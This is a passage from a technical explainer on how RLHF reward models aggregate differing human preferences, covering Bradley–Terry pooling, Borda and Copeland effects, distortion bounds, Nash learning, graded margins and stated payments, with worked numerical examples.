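The developer can estimate only the product of β and the difference in value from a person's choices, so separating the two requires some pairs whose difference is already known. The developer can give everyone the same anchor pairs, in which one answer contains a planted mistake that should matter equally to everyone. If the difference is 1 unit, an annotator who picks the better answer 88% of the time has a β of 2, and one who picks it 62% of the time has a β of 0.5. Dividing each person's log-odds on the other pairs by their β puts everyone on the same scale.

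The correction depends on the choice of anchors. If a planted medical error alarms one annotator more than another, the estimate of β will include some of the difference in strength that the developer wants to measure. An annotator may also judge facts more carefully than tone, so a β estimated from factual mistakes may be wrong for jokes.

Annotators with a stake in the result can exaggerate their preferences in two ways. One of the sixty who faintly prefer A can choose it every time instead of 73% of the time, which makes the preference look as strong as the data allow. Annotators can also pretend to be careless on the anchor pairs. If their true β is 1 but they make it look like 0.25, the developer will multiply their other log-odds by four, and an honest 73% frequency for A will count as a difference of 4 instead of 1.

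## What pooling many people's choices does to the recovered strength

Developers seldom have enough comparisons from one person to measure how strong that person's preferences are, so they fit a single Bradley–Terry model to everybody's choices together. Pooling preserves some information about strength. In the running example, with β at 1 for everyone, each of the sixty chooses A 73.1% of the time and each of the forty 1.8%. The choice frequency for A across the whole group is

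0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 44.6%

B wins, which is the right result for average utility, even though sixty people prefer A.

The fitted model correctly identifies the preferred answer but underestimates the size of the gap. A frequency of 44.6% corresponds to log-odds of −0.22, whereas A is worth 1 unit less than B to the average annotator. This error matters when a developer chooses between improvements on different questions. If everybody preferred one answer to some other question by 0.3 units, the model would rank that gap as larger, although the average preference is less than a third as strong.

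Pooling can also produce the wrong winner. If seventy-five annotators mildly prefer A and twenty-five strongly prefer B, A is chosen 55.3% of the time and wins, even though B is better by an average of 0.25 units per person.

### Why extra strength adds so little

The logistic curve is steep near 50% and almost flat near 0 and 100%, so once a person nearly always chooses B, a stronger preference barely changes how often they choose it. The table keeps the preferences of the sixty fixed and varies only how strongly the forty prefer B.

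| Strength of the forty's preference | True average gap (A minus B) | Choice frequency for A | Gap in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 54.6% | +0.19 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 48.6% | −0.05 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 44.6% | −0.22 |
| 8 | −2.6 | 43.9% | −0.25 |

Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 makes A much worse for the group, but A's frequency falls by only 0.7 percentage points.

We can measure each person's influence by how far their choice frequency is from 50%. A preference of strength 1 moves that frequency by 23 points and a preference of strength 4 moves it by 48, so one strong annotator counts as much as 2.1 mild ones instead of 4. Even the strongest preference can't move it by more than 50 points. A should win only if more than 80 of the hundred annotators mildly prefer it, but in the pooled data 68 are enough.

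More careful annotators make this problem worse. If everyone's β is 2 instead of 1, the sixty choose A 88% of the time, A's overall frequency rises to 52.9%, and the wrong answer wins. As β grows further, the pooled frequency approaches the share of people who prefer A. If β is 0.1, choices stay on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. A's frequency is then 47.6%, and dividing the log-odds by β gives −0.98, almost exactly the true average. But the developer needs about 1,700 comparisons to distinguish 47.6% from 50% by two standard errors, compared with about 340 for the original 44.6%.

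### Different populations, identical data

Collecting more comparisons does not solve the problem, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same choices. When β is 1, all three of these populations choose A half the time.

| Population | Choice frequency for A | True average gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| 67.6% prefer A by 1, and 32.4% prefer B by 4 | 50% | −0.62 |
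| 67.6% prefer B by 1, and 32.4% prefer A by 4 | 50% | +0.62 |

If each annotator answers once and anonymously, the data from any of these populations look like a series of fair coin tosses. B is better in the second population and A in the third, so a rule based on these data that picks the right answer for one must pick the wrong answer for the other.

Halpern and colleagues point out that this ambiguity arises for every curve linking differences in value to choice probabilities, except a straight line. With a straight line, each extra unit of strength would change the choice frequency by the same amount, so the average frequency would give the average difference. Gölz and colleagues mention a simple case from earlier work on voting, in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it. The vote totals are then unbiased estimates of total utility.

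*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves that nobody can learn people's average reward from anonymous comparisons. It also gives a reason to keep the average as the goal. Choices depend only on differences in value, so even perfect data on individuals would not reveal anyone's zero point. Under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's values ranks the answers the same way wherever the zero points are. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person, for example, could pick a different answer if one person's zero point moved.

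### Why the fitted model ranks answers by Borda score

Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda scores if the developer knows every choice frequency exactly and the model can give each answer any reward.

Training adjusts an answer's reward until no small change would improve the fit. In the Bradley–Terry model, that happens when the answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. If r_y is the reward of answer y, and z is a rival drawn at random from the answers used in the comparisons, then

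Borda score of y = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z)))

The right-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of r_y for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

An answer can get a high Borda score by winning often, even if no one likes it much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader who judge summaries of different lengths.

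| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but get the highest reward, because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with short summaries and 50.3% with long ones. Two of the three types slightly prefer medium to short, and together they outweigh the one type that strongly prefers short. The same happens when medium summaries are compared with long ones.

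Borda scores also depend on which rivals the developer includes. In another of their examples, half the annotators value answers X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average, 5, compared with 4.5 for X and 4 for Z. When X and Y are equally common, Y gets the highest reward if Z makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons, but X does if Z makes up 4%. Y beats X only 50.2% of the time, while X beats Z 57% of the time and Y beats Z 52% of the time, so a slightly larger share of comparisons with Z is enough to reverse the order, even with unlimited data.

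Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals in opinion surveys. In one, the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The team treated the options as rival answers and estimated the value of each to Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value, but the option next to it had the highest Borda score, even though each group ranked it only second or third. A modest change in how often each option appeared as a rival put a different option first. The values come from a model of how people choose, so the survey shows that the two rankings can differ on real opinions, but it doesn't show which ranking is right.

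### Taking a majority vote before fitting

Some developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's choices as noise. With a large panel, this removes the only remaining evidence of strength, because the reward model can no longer distinguish a 51% win from a 99% win.

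The resulting model follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. Its winner can differ from the Borda winner. In the earlier example with a clumsy third answer, C, the sixty ranked the answers A, B, C and the forty ranked them B, C, A. B had the highest Borda score, 70%, because nobody ranked it last. Under Copeland, A wins because it beats both B and C by sixty to forty.

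Discarding the size of each majority can also help, depending on how preference strengths are distributed. In *The Sign Estimator*, El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias (2025) replace the usual training objective with one that penalises the model only for predicting the wrong winner. They prove that under mild assumptions this ranks answers correctly by average utility, which the standard method does not guarantee. It would work, for example, if preference strengths were spread symmetrically around their average, because the majority and the average would then favour the same answer. The preferences of the seventy-five and the twenty-five are not symmetric in this way. A wins 55.3% of their choices, so a method that follows the majority will choose A.

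### The loss that no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility a developer can lose by working from pooled comparisons. In their model, each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and these utilities can differ between people in any way. Each person compares randomly drawn answers and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and a shared β. The developer sees unlimited comparisons but only one from each person.

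They prove that, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion (the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the one achieved) below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

For large β, this is about β/2. The table also gives the highest distortion that ranking by Borda score can have in this model.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit when ranking by Borda score |
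|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The running example corresponds to a β of 4, because its largest gap of 4 units becomes a gap of 1 on this scale.

The formula compares how much preferences of two strengths change a person's choice frequency per unit of utility. With β at 4, a very faint preference changes the frequency by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 units. A preference of strength 1 changes it by 48.2 points, or 0.482 points for every 0.01 units. Per unit of utility, the faint preference therefore has 2.07 times as much influence (1/0.482) as the preference of strength 1.

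To prove that this loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose best answer can't be identified from the data. With β at 4, about 2% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 98% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The 2% nearly always choose the special answer, and the 98% choose the other answer over it 51% of the time, so overall it wins exactly half its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the other answers, so those comparisons also split evenly.

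The special answer has an average utility of 0.0203, which is 2.07 times the 0.0098 of every other answer. But every comparison is equally likely to go either way, so the developer can only guess which answer is special. With a thousand answers, the guess will almost always be wrong.

Most populations are less extreme. If the group of seventy-five people and the group of twenty-five both value the answer they like less at 0, choosing A gives 75 units of utility and choosing B gives 100, or 1.33 times as much.

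### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It treats training as a game between two versions of the chatbot instead of giving each answer a reward. Each version writes an answer, and the version whose answer annotators prefer wins. The method looks for a version that no other version would beat more than half the time.

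Such a version always exists if the chatbot can choose its answers partly by chance. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer loses to one of the others, but a suitable random mixture of the three doesn't lose to any of them. Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers approximate it by training the chatbot against its own earlier versions.

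The guarantee follows from the two slopes. Let s be the logistic curve's height above 50% at a strength of 1, which is 0.482 when β is 4. If two answers are worth u and v to a person, the chance that the person chooses the answer worth u is at most

1/2 + (β/4) × u − s × v

Now compare the version that Nash learning finds, with average utility U, and the best possible version, with average utility U*. The Nash version wins at least half the time, so averaging over people and answers gives

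0 ≤ (β/4) × U − s × U*

U* is therefore at most (β/4)/s times U, which is exactly the unavoidable distortion.

Ranking by Borda score has a weaker guarantee because the winner may never have been compared directly with the best answer. We know only that it did at least as well as the best answer against the average alternative. The proof therefore has to compare both answers with that alternative, which uses the slopes twice and squares the limit. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations in which the distortion is about β when β is large, twice the unavoidable amount.

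Nash learning would choose Y in the example with X, Y and Z, however often Z appeared in the comparisons, because Y beats both rivals. But it would still choose medium-length summaries, which win 50.3% of the time against both alternatives. It would also choose A for both the seventy-five and the twenty-five, because with only two answers it picks the one that wins more than half the choices.

### When standard training goes badly wrong

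Standard training can do much worse once engineers penalise the chatbot for straying from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three answers, which we can call popular, passable and niche. Here is a small version of their example with β at 5.

| | Value of popular | Value of passable | Value of niche |
|---|---|---|---|
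| 97% of people | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the popular answer appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as either of the others. The passable answer beats the popular one 3.2% of the time, and the niche answer beats it 3.6% of the time because of the 3%. The reward model therefore ranks the niche answer above the passable one, although most people would prefer the passable one in a direct comparison.

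This does harm only if the chatbot can't learn to write the popular answer, which has the highest reward. Suppose the starting model almost never writes that answer, and the penalty stops training from making it much more common. Training then favours the niche answer, with an average utility of 0.03, over the passable answer, with an average utility of 0.19. In a similar example with β at 10, the passable answer's average utility is about 500 times the niche answer's.

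If the developer chooses the two answers in each pair together instead of drawing them independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so its rankings could have this problem. Nash learning keeps its guarantee no matter how the developer chooses the pairs, as long as every pair sometimes appears.

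In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply that shares an author with the original paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between how often each answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. They study standard training with a cap on extreme rewards, and let B be a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between those two frequencies. For typical strengths of the penalty, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one source as in the other, B is about 3. The mismatch is enormous in the example with the popular answer.

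When the two sources match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, so standard training is as good as the best possible method up to that constant. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make standard training fail. A developer can make the two sources match by collecting comparisons between answers that the starting model wrote. But the bound still allows a large loss when β is large, and the seventy-five and the twenty-five would still get the wrong answer.

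### Losses for particular groups

A method that works well for the average user can still fail some groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Its method gives users different mixtures of answers depending on which groups they belong to. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the chatbot is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

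They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, which always favoured the coffee they had rated higher. The team measured the distortion for six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. In the worst-off group, it averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. With no training, which meant serving all four coffees equally often, it was 1.12. Ordinary Nash learning was therefore worse for that group than no training, although it improved the average for the whole population.

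The theory gives no guarantee in this test, because perfectly consistent choices correspond to an infinite β. The modest losses suggest that the worst cases are unusual, but the test also limited how large the losses could be. Neither the trained mixtures nor the ideal ones could serve any one coffee more than about 73% of the time, so they could not differ very much.

### Two answers from the same person

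A developer can learn more by recording which answers came from the same person. An even split may mean that individuals waver or that they fall into two fixed camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that everyone considers the answers tied and picks one at random because the form allows nothing else. Depending on the cause, a developer might average out the wavering, give the two camps different answers, or ask a better question about the tie.

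Asking the same person twice helps distinguish individual wavering from lasting disagreement between people. In the running example, two different annotators would disagree 49.4% of the time, but one annotator asked twice would give different answers only 25.0% of the time. If all hundred annotators preferred B by 0.22 units, the overall choice frequency would be the same, but both rates would be 49.4%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two rates measures exactly how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators. To detect hidden ties, the developer can let some annotators decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on synthetic data, and their calculations assume that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first.

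Asking each annotator the same question twice is not enough to recover the average strength of preference. Suppose half the annotators prefer A by 1.36 units and half prefer B by 2.24. They choose A 44.6% of the time and contradict themselves 25.0% of the time, the same rates as the sixty and the forty. But their average gap is −0.44 instead of −1.

Developers can learn more from comparisons of different pairs if they know how the pairs are related. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study annotators whose values are weighted sums of known features, such as humour and detail. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent to a feature from one split evenly between strong supporters and opponents. Under mild conditions, two comparisons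 per person can be enough to recover the full distribution of weights. For example, if people compare answers with and without jokes on two unrelated questions, about a quarter of those who are indifferent to jokes will choose the joke both times, while nearly all strong supporters will.

The training method has to use this information. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with several comparisons per person, their lower limit on distortion holds for any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer in majority votes. Standard training and Nash learning are both such methods. In the example with the special answer, the best answer can lose all of these votes, so a method has to detect that a few people consistently choose it.

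Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons from the same annotator to approximately correct the standard method for differences between people. They also study a case with much richer data, in which every type of user judges every pair. For this case, they find a way to train the chatbot directly on the judgments, without a reward model, that would reach the highest average reward given enough data. But it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no such method can use the rest. To use all the data, the developer has to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources.

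### Choosing the best of three

Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal which answers appeal to the same people. Suppose A contains a joke, while B and C are nearly identical plain answers. In one population, half the people want the joke, and the other half want a plain answer but don't care which. In another, people's opinions of the three answers are unrelated, and each answer is equally popular.

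| | Joke lovers and plain readers | Unrelated opinions |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| A against C | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| B against C | 50% choose B | 50% choose B |
| Best of A, B and C | 50%, 25% and 25% | 33% each |

The pairwise choices are identical, but the choices among three answers differ. In the population of joke lovers and plain readers, B and C split the same supporters, so A is chosen twice as often as either.

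*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, gives a general result of this kind. According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, two-way comparisons provide no information about correlations between people's opinions of different answers, but enough three-way rankings do. Halpern and colleagues report that choosing the best of three is sufficient for nearly complete identification if people's hidden values follow the kind of model the proof assumes. They add that other signals, such as response time, can also carry information about strength.

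### Gaining influence by never wavering

The sixty annotators who prefer A can overturn the pooled result by always choosing it, which raises its overall frequency from 44.6% to 60.7%. Only 21 of them need to do this if everyone else answers as before. The forty who prefer B can do little to counter this, since they already choose B 98.2% of the time, and never choosing A would lower its frequency by just 0.7 percentage points. If all the annotators always choose the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the choices, and the pooled model reflects only how many people prefer each answer.

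Asking each person twice doesn't prevent this, because a mild supporter who answers A both times looks just like a strong one. It is harder to detect than an inflated score because each of the sixty really does prefer A, so none of their answers is false.

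## Asking for strength directly: graded answers and stated payments

Developers can also ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. Most who ask offer a few verbal grades, but one research team asked for amounts of money instead.

### What laboratories have done with grades

Meta collected grades on a large scale for *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators chose between two answers, then marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons and reduced each one to a winner and a loser. It then put the grade back into the training formula as a margin, m:

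loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser − m)

The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. With a margin, the winner's reward must be m units further ahead to give the same loss. Meta used larger margins for higher grades and found that this made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two answers clearly differed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported removing the margin because it helped less with more data.

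Lambert reports that most developers who collect grades keep only which answer was preferred, and that no method of using the strength of the preference has become standard. Researchers still disagree about what number to assign to each grade. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a reward model trained on grades from GPT-4o instead of people. Its training multiplies the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 3 for "better" and 10 for "much better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) turns grades into margins and by default spaces them evenly, as 1, 2, 3 and so on.

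These numbers can decide the winner. Suppose eighty people find A slightly better and twenty find B much better. If the numbers serve as weights, even spacing gives A 80 points and B 60, so A wins. INF-ORM's numbers give A 80 points and B 200, so B wins.

The result also depends on how the formula uses the reported strengths. In the running example, sixty people prefer A by 1 unit and forty prefer B by 4, so A is worth 1 unit less than B on average. The table shows the gap between A and B that each method would fit if everyone always chose the answer they prefer and honestly reported how strongly they prefer it.

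| Method | Fitted gap (A minus B) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | +0.41 | A |
| Margins of 1 and 4 | +0.35 | A |
| Margins of 0 and 3 | −0.48 | B |
| Weights of 1 and 4 | −0.98 | B |
| Squared error on the stated gaps | −1.00 | B |

Margins do little for the forty because there is a limit to how hard a single comparison can pull the rewards apart, however large its margin. Suppose the two rewards are equal, and the margin is 1 for the sixty who prefer A and 4 for the forty who prefer B. Each of the sixty pulls towards A with 73% of the maximum force, and each of the forty pulls towards B with 98%, so A wins by 44 to 39. Lowering both margins by 1 reduces the pull of each of the sixty to 50%, and B wins, although the difference between the grades is the same. Weights proportional to strength avoid this problem because each side's total weight is then proportional to its total utility.

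### Small gains on benchmarks

Grades have improved reward models only slightly in tests. In the NVIDIA study of scores and comparisons, giving stronger preferences more weight raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref, a dataset where 227 crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear. Its method trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to an annotator's clear preferences than to the same annotator's slight ones. It never compares grades from different people, so it does not matter if one person says "clear" more readily than another.

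The grades added 0.6 percentage points on the RewardBench 2 benchmark compared with plain Bradley–Terry training, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The team suggests that people report the strength of their preferences unreliably, and that too few comparisons had different grades to learn from. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed added 3.0 points. But agreement can't replace strength when people want different things, because a pair that splits annotators sixty to forty has low agreement no matter how strongly the forty feel.

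These benchmarks check whether a reward model puts the better answer first, so they would show little benefit from grades even if the grades measured strength perfectly. Kaufmann and colleagues propose also measuring how closely the predicted gaps between answers match the true gaps. They could do this in simulations, but real datasets don't contain the true gaps.

Annotators may find it easier to compare two preferences than to grade one. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger, then using the weaker preference's reward gap as the margin for the stronger one. An annotator who exaggerates one preference must then understate the other. The answers still don't show whether one person cares more than another.

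### Why choices cannot settle conflicts between questions

Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove that choices alone can't always identify the best version of a chatbot. In their example, two versions differ on only two questions. The first version gives the better medical answer, and the second writes the better poem.

Suppose two developers agree about which answer to each question is better, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers the first version overall, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers the second. They always make the same choice when comparing answers to the same question, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm given only these choices must recommend the same version to both and will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more of these comparisons doesn't help, because they would answer those identically too.

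The proof assumes that the developers never waver. If they did, their choice frequencies might reveal which improvement matters more. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people can choose almost unanimously even when little is at stake, and that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair.

Training does trade some questions off against others. The two researchers followed 100 pairs of answers while training a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs was higher at the end than at the start. Nothing in the training data indicated which pairs it was acceptable to do worse on.

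### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, an amount economists call willingness to pay. Money has an advantage over grades because $5 is five times as much as $1, whereas nobody knows how many times stronger "much better" is than "slightly better".

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments. The questions and answers came from Chatbot Arena and a dataset of Anthropic's. Annotators reported that naming an amount made each judgment only about 6–10% slower. In one example with a high amount, 6.34, someone had asked about common data structures, and the worse answer consisted of a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low amount, 0.13, both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative.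 (Some judgments used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of dollars.)

Training then fits the amounts directly. If w is the amount stated for replacing answer y with answer y′, the reward model minimises the sum of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

A squared error penalizes each extra bit of distance between the reward gap and a stated amount more than the last, so the fitted gap between two answers is the average of the stated amounts. In the running example, this is exactly −1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, the version with the highest average reward is then the one the developer likes best, assuming that the stated amounts are honest and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the developer. Their experiments use DPO with the same squared error, which they call cardinal DPO.

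### Results with stated amounts

The clearest test used pairs of chatbot versions that differed on only three questions, few enough for annotators to judge each version as a whole. Annotators chose between the answers to each question, stated payment amounts, and then said which version they preferred. Across 401 cases, training on the payment amounts favoured the preferred version 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

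The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 91.7% of them and ordinary DPO in 33.3%. The figures add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as right when the annotator liked the two versions equally. If there were 12 such ties, as the percentages imply, cardinal DPO was right in 32 of the other 36 cases and ordinary DPO in 4. This is good evidence that people can state amounts consistent with their overall preferences, at least when they consider three questions together. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which may make the advantage look larger than it is.

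A second experiment replaced people with a reward model that supplied exact preference strengths. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. This shows how much knowing preference strengths can help when they are measured without error.

In the third experiment, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter chatbot on the annotators' actual judgments. The first five rows of the table show how often each method ranked two answers the same way the annotator had.

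| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on the important pairs and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But both methods were close to chance overall, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, cardinal DPO agreed with annotators on 65.0% of pairs and ordinary DPO on 50.0%. With a stronger one, both agreed on 34.0%. The Arena-Hard score rose by more than half, but from a very low base.

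### What the payment study leaves open

The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from economics that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly. That is reassuring about honest annotators, but an annotator who wants a particular result can inflate a hypothetical amount without paying more. The five annotators earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, and had no evident stake in the chatbot, so the study doesn't test whether people with a stake would exaggerate.

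The researchers also aim to satisfy a single developer, and they say they are not combining different people's preferences. For each training pair, only one annotator stated an amount. In a separate check, annotators agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

If the method were used for a whole population, people's amounts would be hard to compare, because a poor person may offer less than a rich person for an improvement that matters more to them. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. This removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care. If the forty felt four times as strongly as the sixty about every question, the division would make everyone's typical preference equally strong, and A would win.

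Dividing by the standard deviation also stops annotators from gaining influence by multiplying all their amounts by ten. But they can still concentrate their influence on a few pairs. The five annotators averaged about 5,000 judgments each. An annotator who stated zero for all but one of 5,000 pairs would have an adjusted amount of about 71 for that pair, whatever amount they named.

### Are numbers too noisy?

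People often judge less accurately when they give numbers than when they compare. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to score items one at a time or to say which of two items had the higher value. They then turned the scores into comparisons and counted the errors.

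| Task | Errors in comparisons | Errors in scores | Time for comparisons | Time for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
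| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparisons were faster and more accurate than scores in every task. If people compared two items by first scoring each one, their scores should have been at least as accurate as their comparisons, so the team concludes that people compare in some other way. The last two tasks have no right answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. These two tasks are the most similar to judging chatbot answers, and their differences in error are small, at 5 and 2 percentage points.

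A score contains more information than a comparison, so it can still be more useful. Shah and colleagues used five workers' answers to estimate the actual numbers. For distances, comparisons had an average squared error of 0.17, against 0.33 for scores. For spelling mistakes, the two were almost equal, at 0.36 for comparisons and 0.35 for scores. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks tested this way.

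Which method is better depends on how noisy each judgment is, not on how many judgments a developer can collect. In their later work on estimation from pairwise comparisons, Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error falls at the same rate for both methods as judgments are added. A developer can compare the noise by trying both methods on a few items with known answers. The same analysis also covers numerical answers about the gap between two items, such as stated payments. If the noise stays the same, very large gaps are no harder to estimate from these answers than small ones, whereas choices give little information about very large gaps.

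### When discarding grades improves a ranking

A ranking can be more accurate when it ignores grades. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that, in their model, counting wins is less likely than adding up everyone's grades to put two items in the wrong order once there are enough comparisons.

This is because, in the model, the true gap between two items affects how often each one wins but not how large the grade is. A person who prefers A is equally likely to say "much better" whether A is far ahead or barely ahead, so the size of the grade gives no information about the gap.

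Suppose A is truly better and wins 60% of comparisons, and every grade is equally likely to be 1 or 3. With 100 comparisons, counting wins has roughly a 2.1% chance of ranking B first, and adding up grades has a 3.5% chance. Adding up grades takes about 26% more comparisons to be equally reliable, because a few 3s for B can outweigh many 1s for A. The disadvantage grows when grades vary more.

Real grades carry information about the gap between two answers. In the *Llama 2* data, the helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time for pairs graded "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the lowest grade. If grades were pure noise, these accuracies would be the same. Annotators also agreed more often on pairs with higher grades. Counting wins is therefore most likely to help when grades mainly reflect how readily each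 person uses strong words.

Xu and colleagues also tested their claim on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they used the ratings of 70% of viewers to pick the better film, either by adding up the differences in ratings or by counting how many viewers preferred each film. They then checked how often the remaining viewers preferred the chosen film. Counting was more accurate, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

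But this test rewards a method for finding the majority's favourite. In the running example, a method that picks A would predict a new annotator's choice correctly 60% of the time, and one that picks B only 40% of the time, so the method that picks A would pass the test even though B has the higher average utility. The theory has the same limitation, because it assumes that every item has one true value for everybody. Recovering the ranking finds the best answer when people share a goal and differ only through error, but when they want different things, a developer may need to know about a minority's strong grades.

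### How far a cap limits exaggeration

A short scale limits how much influence an annotator can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the developer offers only "slightly better", which counts as 1, and "much better", which counts as w. If everyone is honest, the sixty who slightly prefer A give it 60 points and the forty who strongly prefer B give it 40 × w, so B wins if w is more than 1.5.

Each of the sixty who exaggerates adds w − 1 points to A's total. The table shows how many of them must exaggerate to overturn B's lead. The last column shows how large a minority must be to win if all its members answer "much better" and everyone else answers "slightly better".

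| Value of "much better" (w) | B's lead if all are honest | Exaggerators needed among the sixty | Minority needed to beat a mild majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 | More than 33% |
| 4 | 100 | 34 | More than 20% |
| 10 | 340 | 38 | More than 9% |

A low cap protects a majority from a small group that exaggerates, but it also limits a small group that truly cares a lot. If the cap w is 2, a minority of 30% can't outvote a majority with mild preferences, even if the minority feels a hundred times as strongly. A higher cap would let that minority win, but it would also let a minority that barely cares win by exaggerating.

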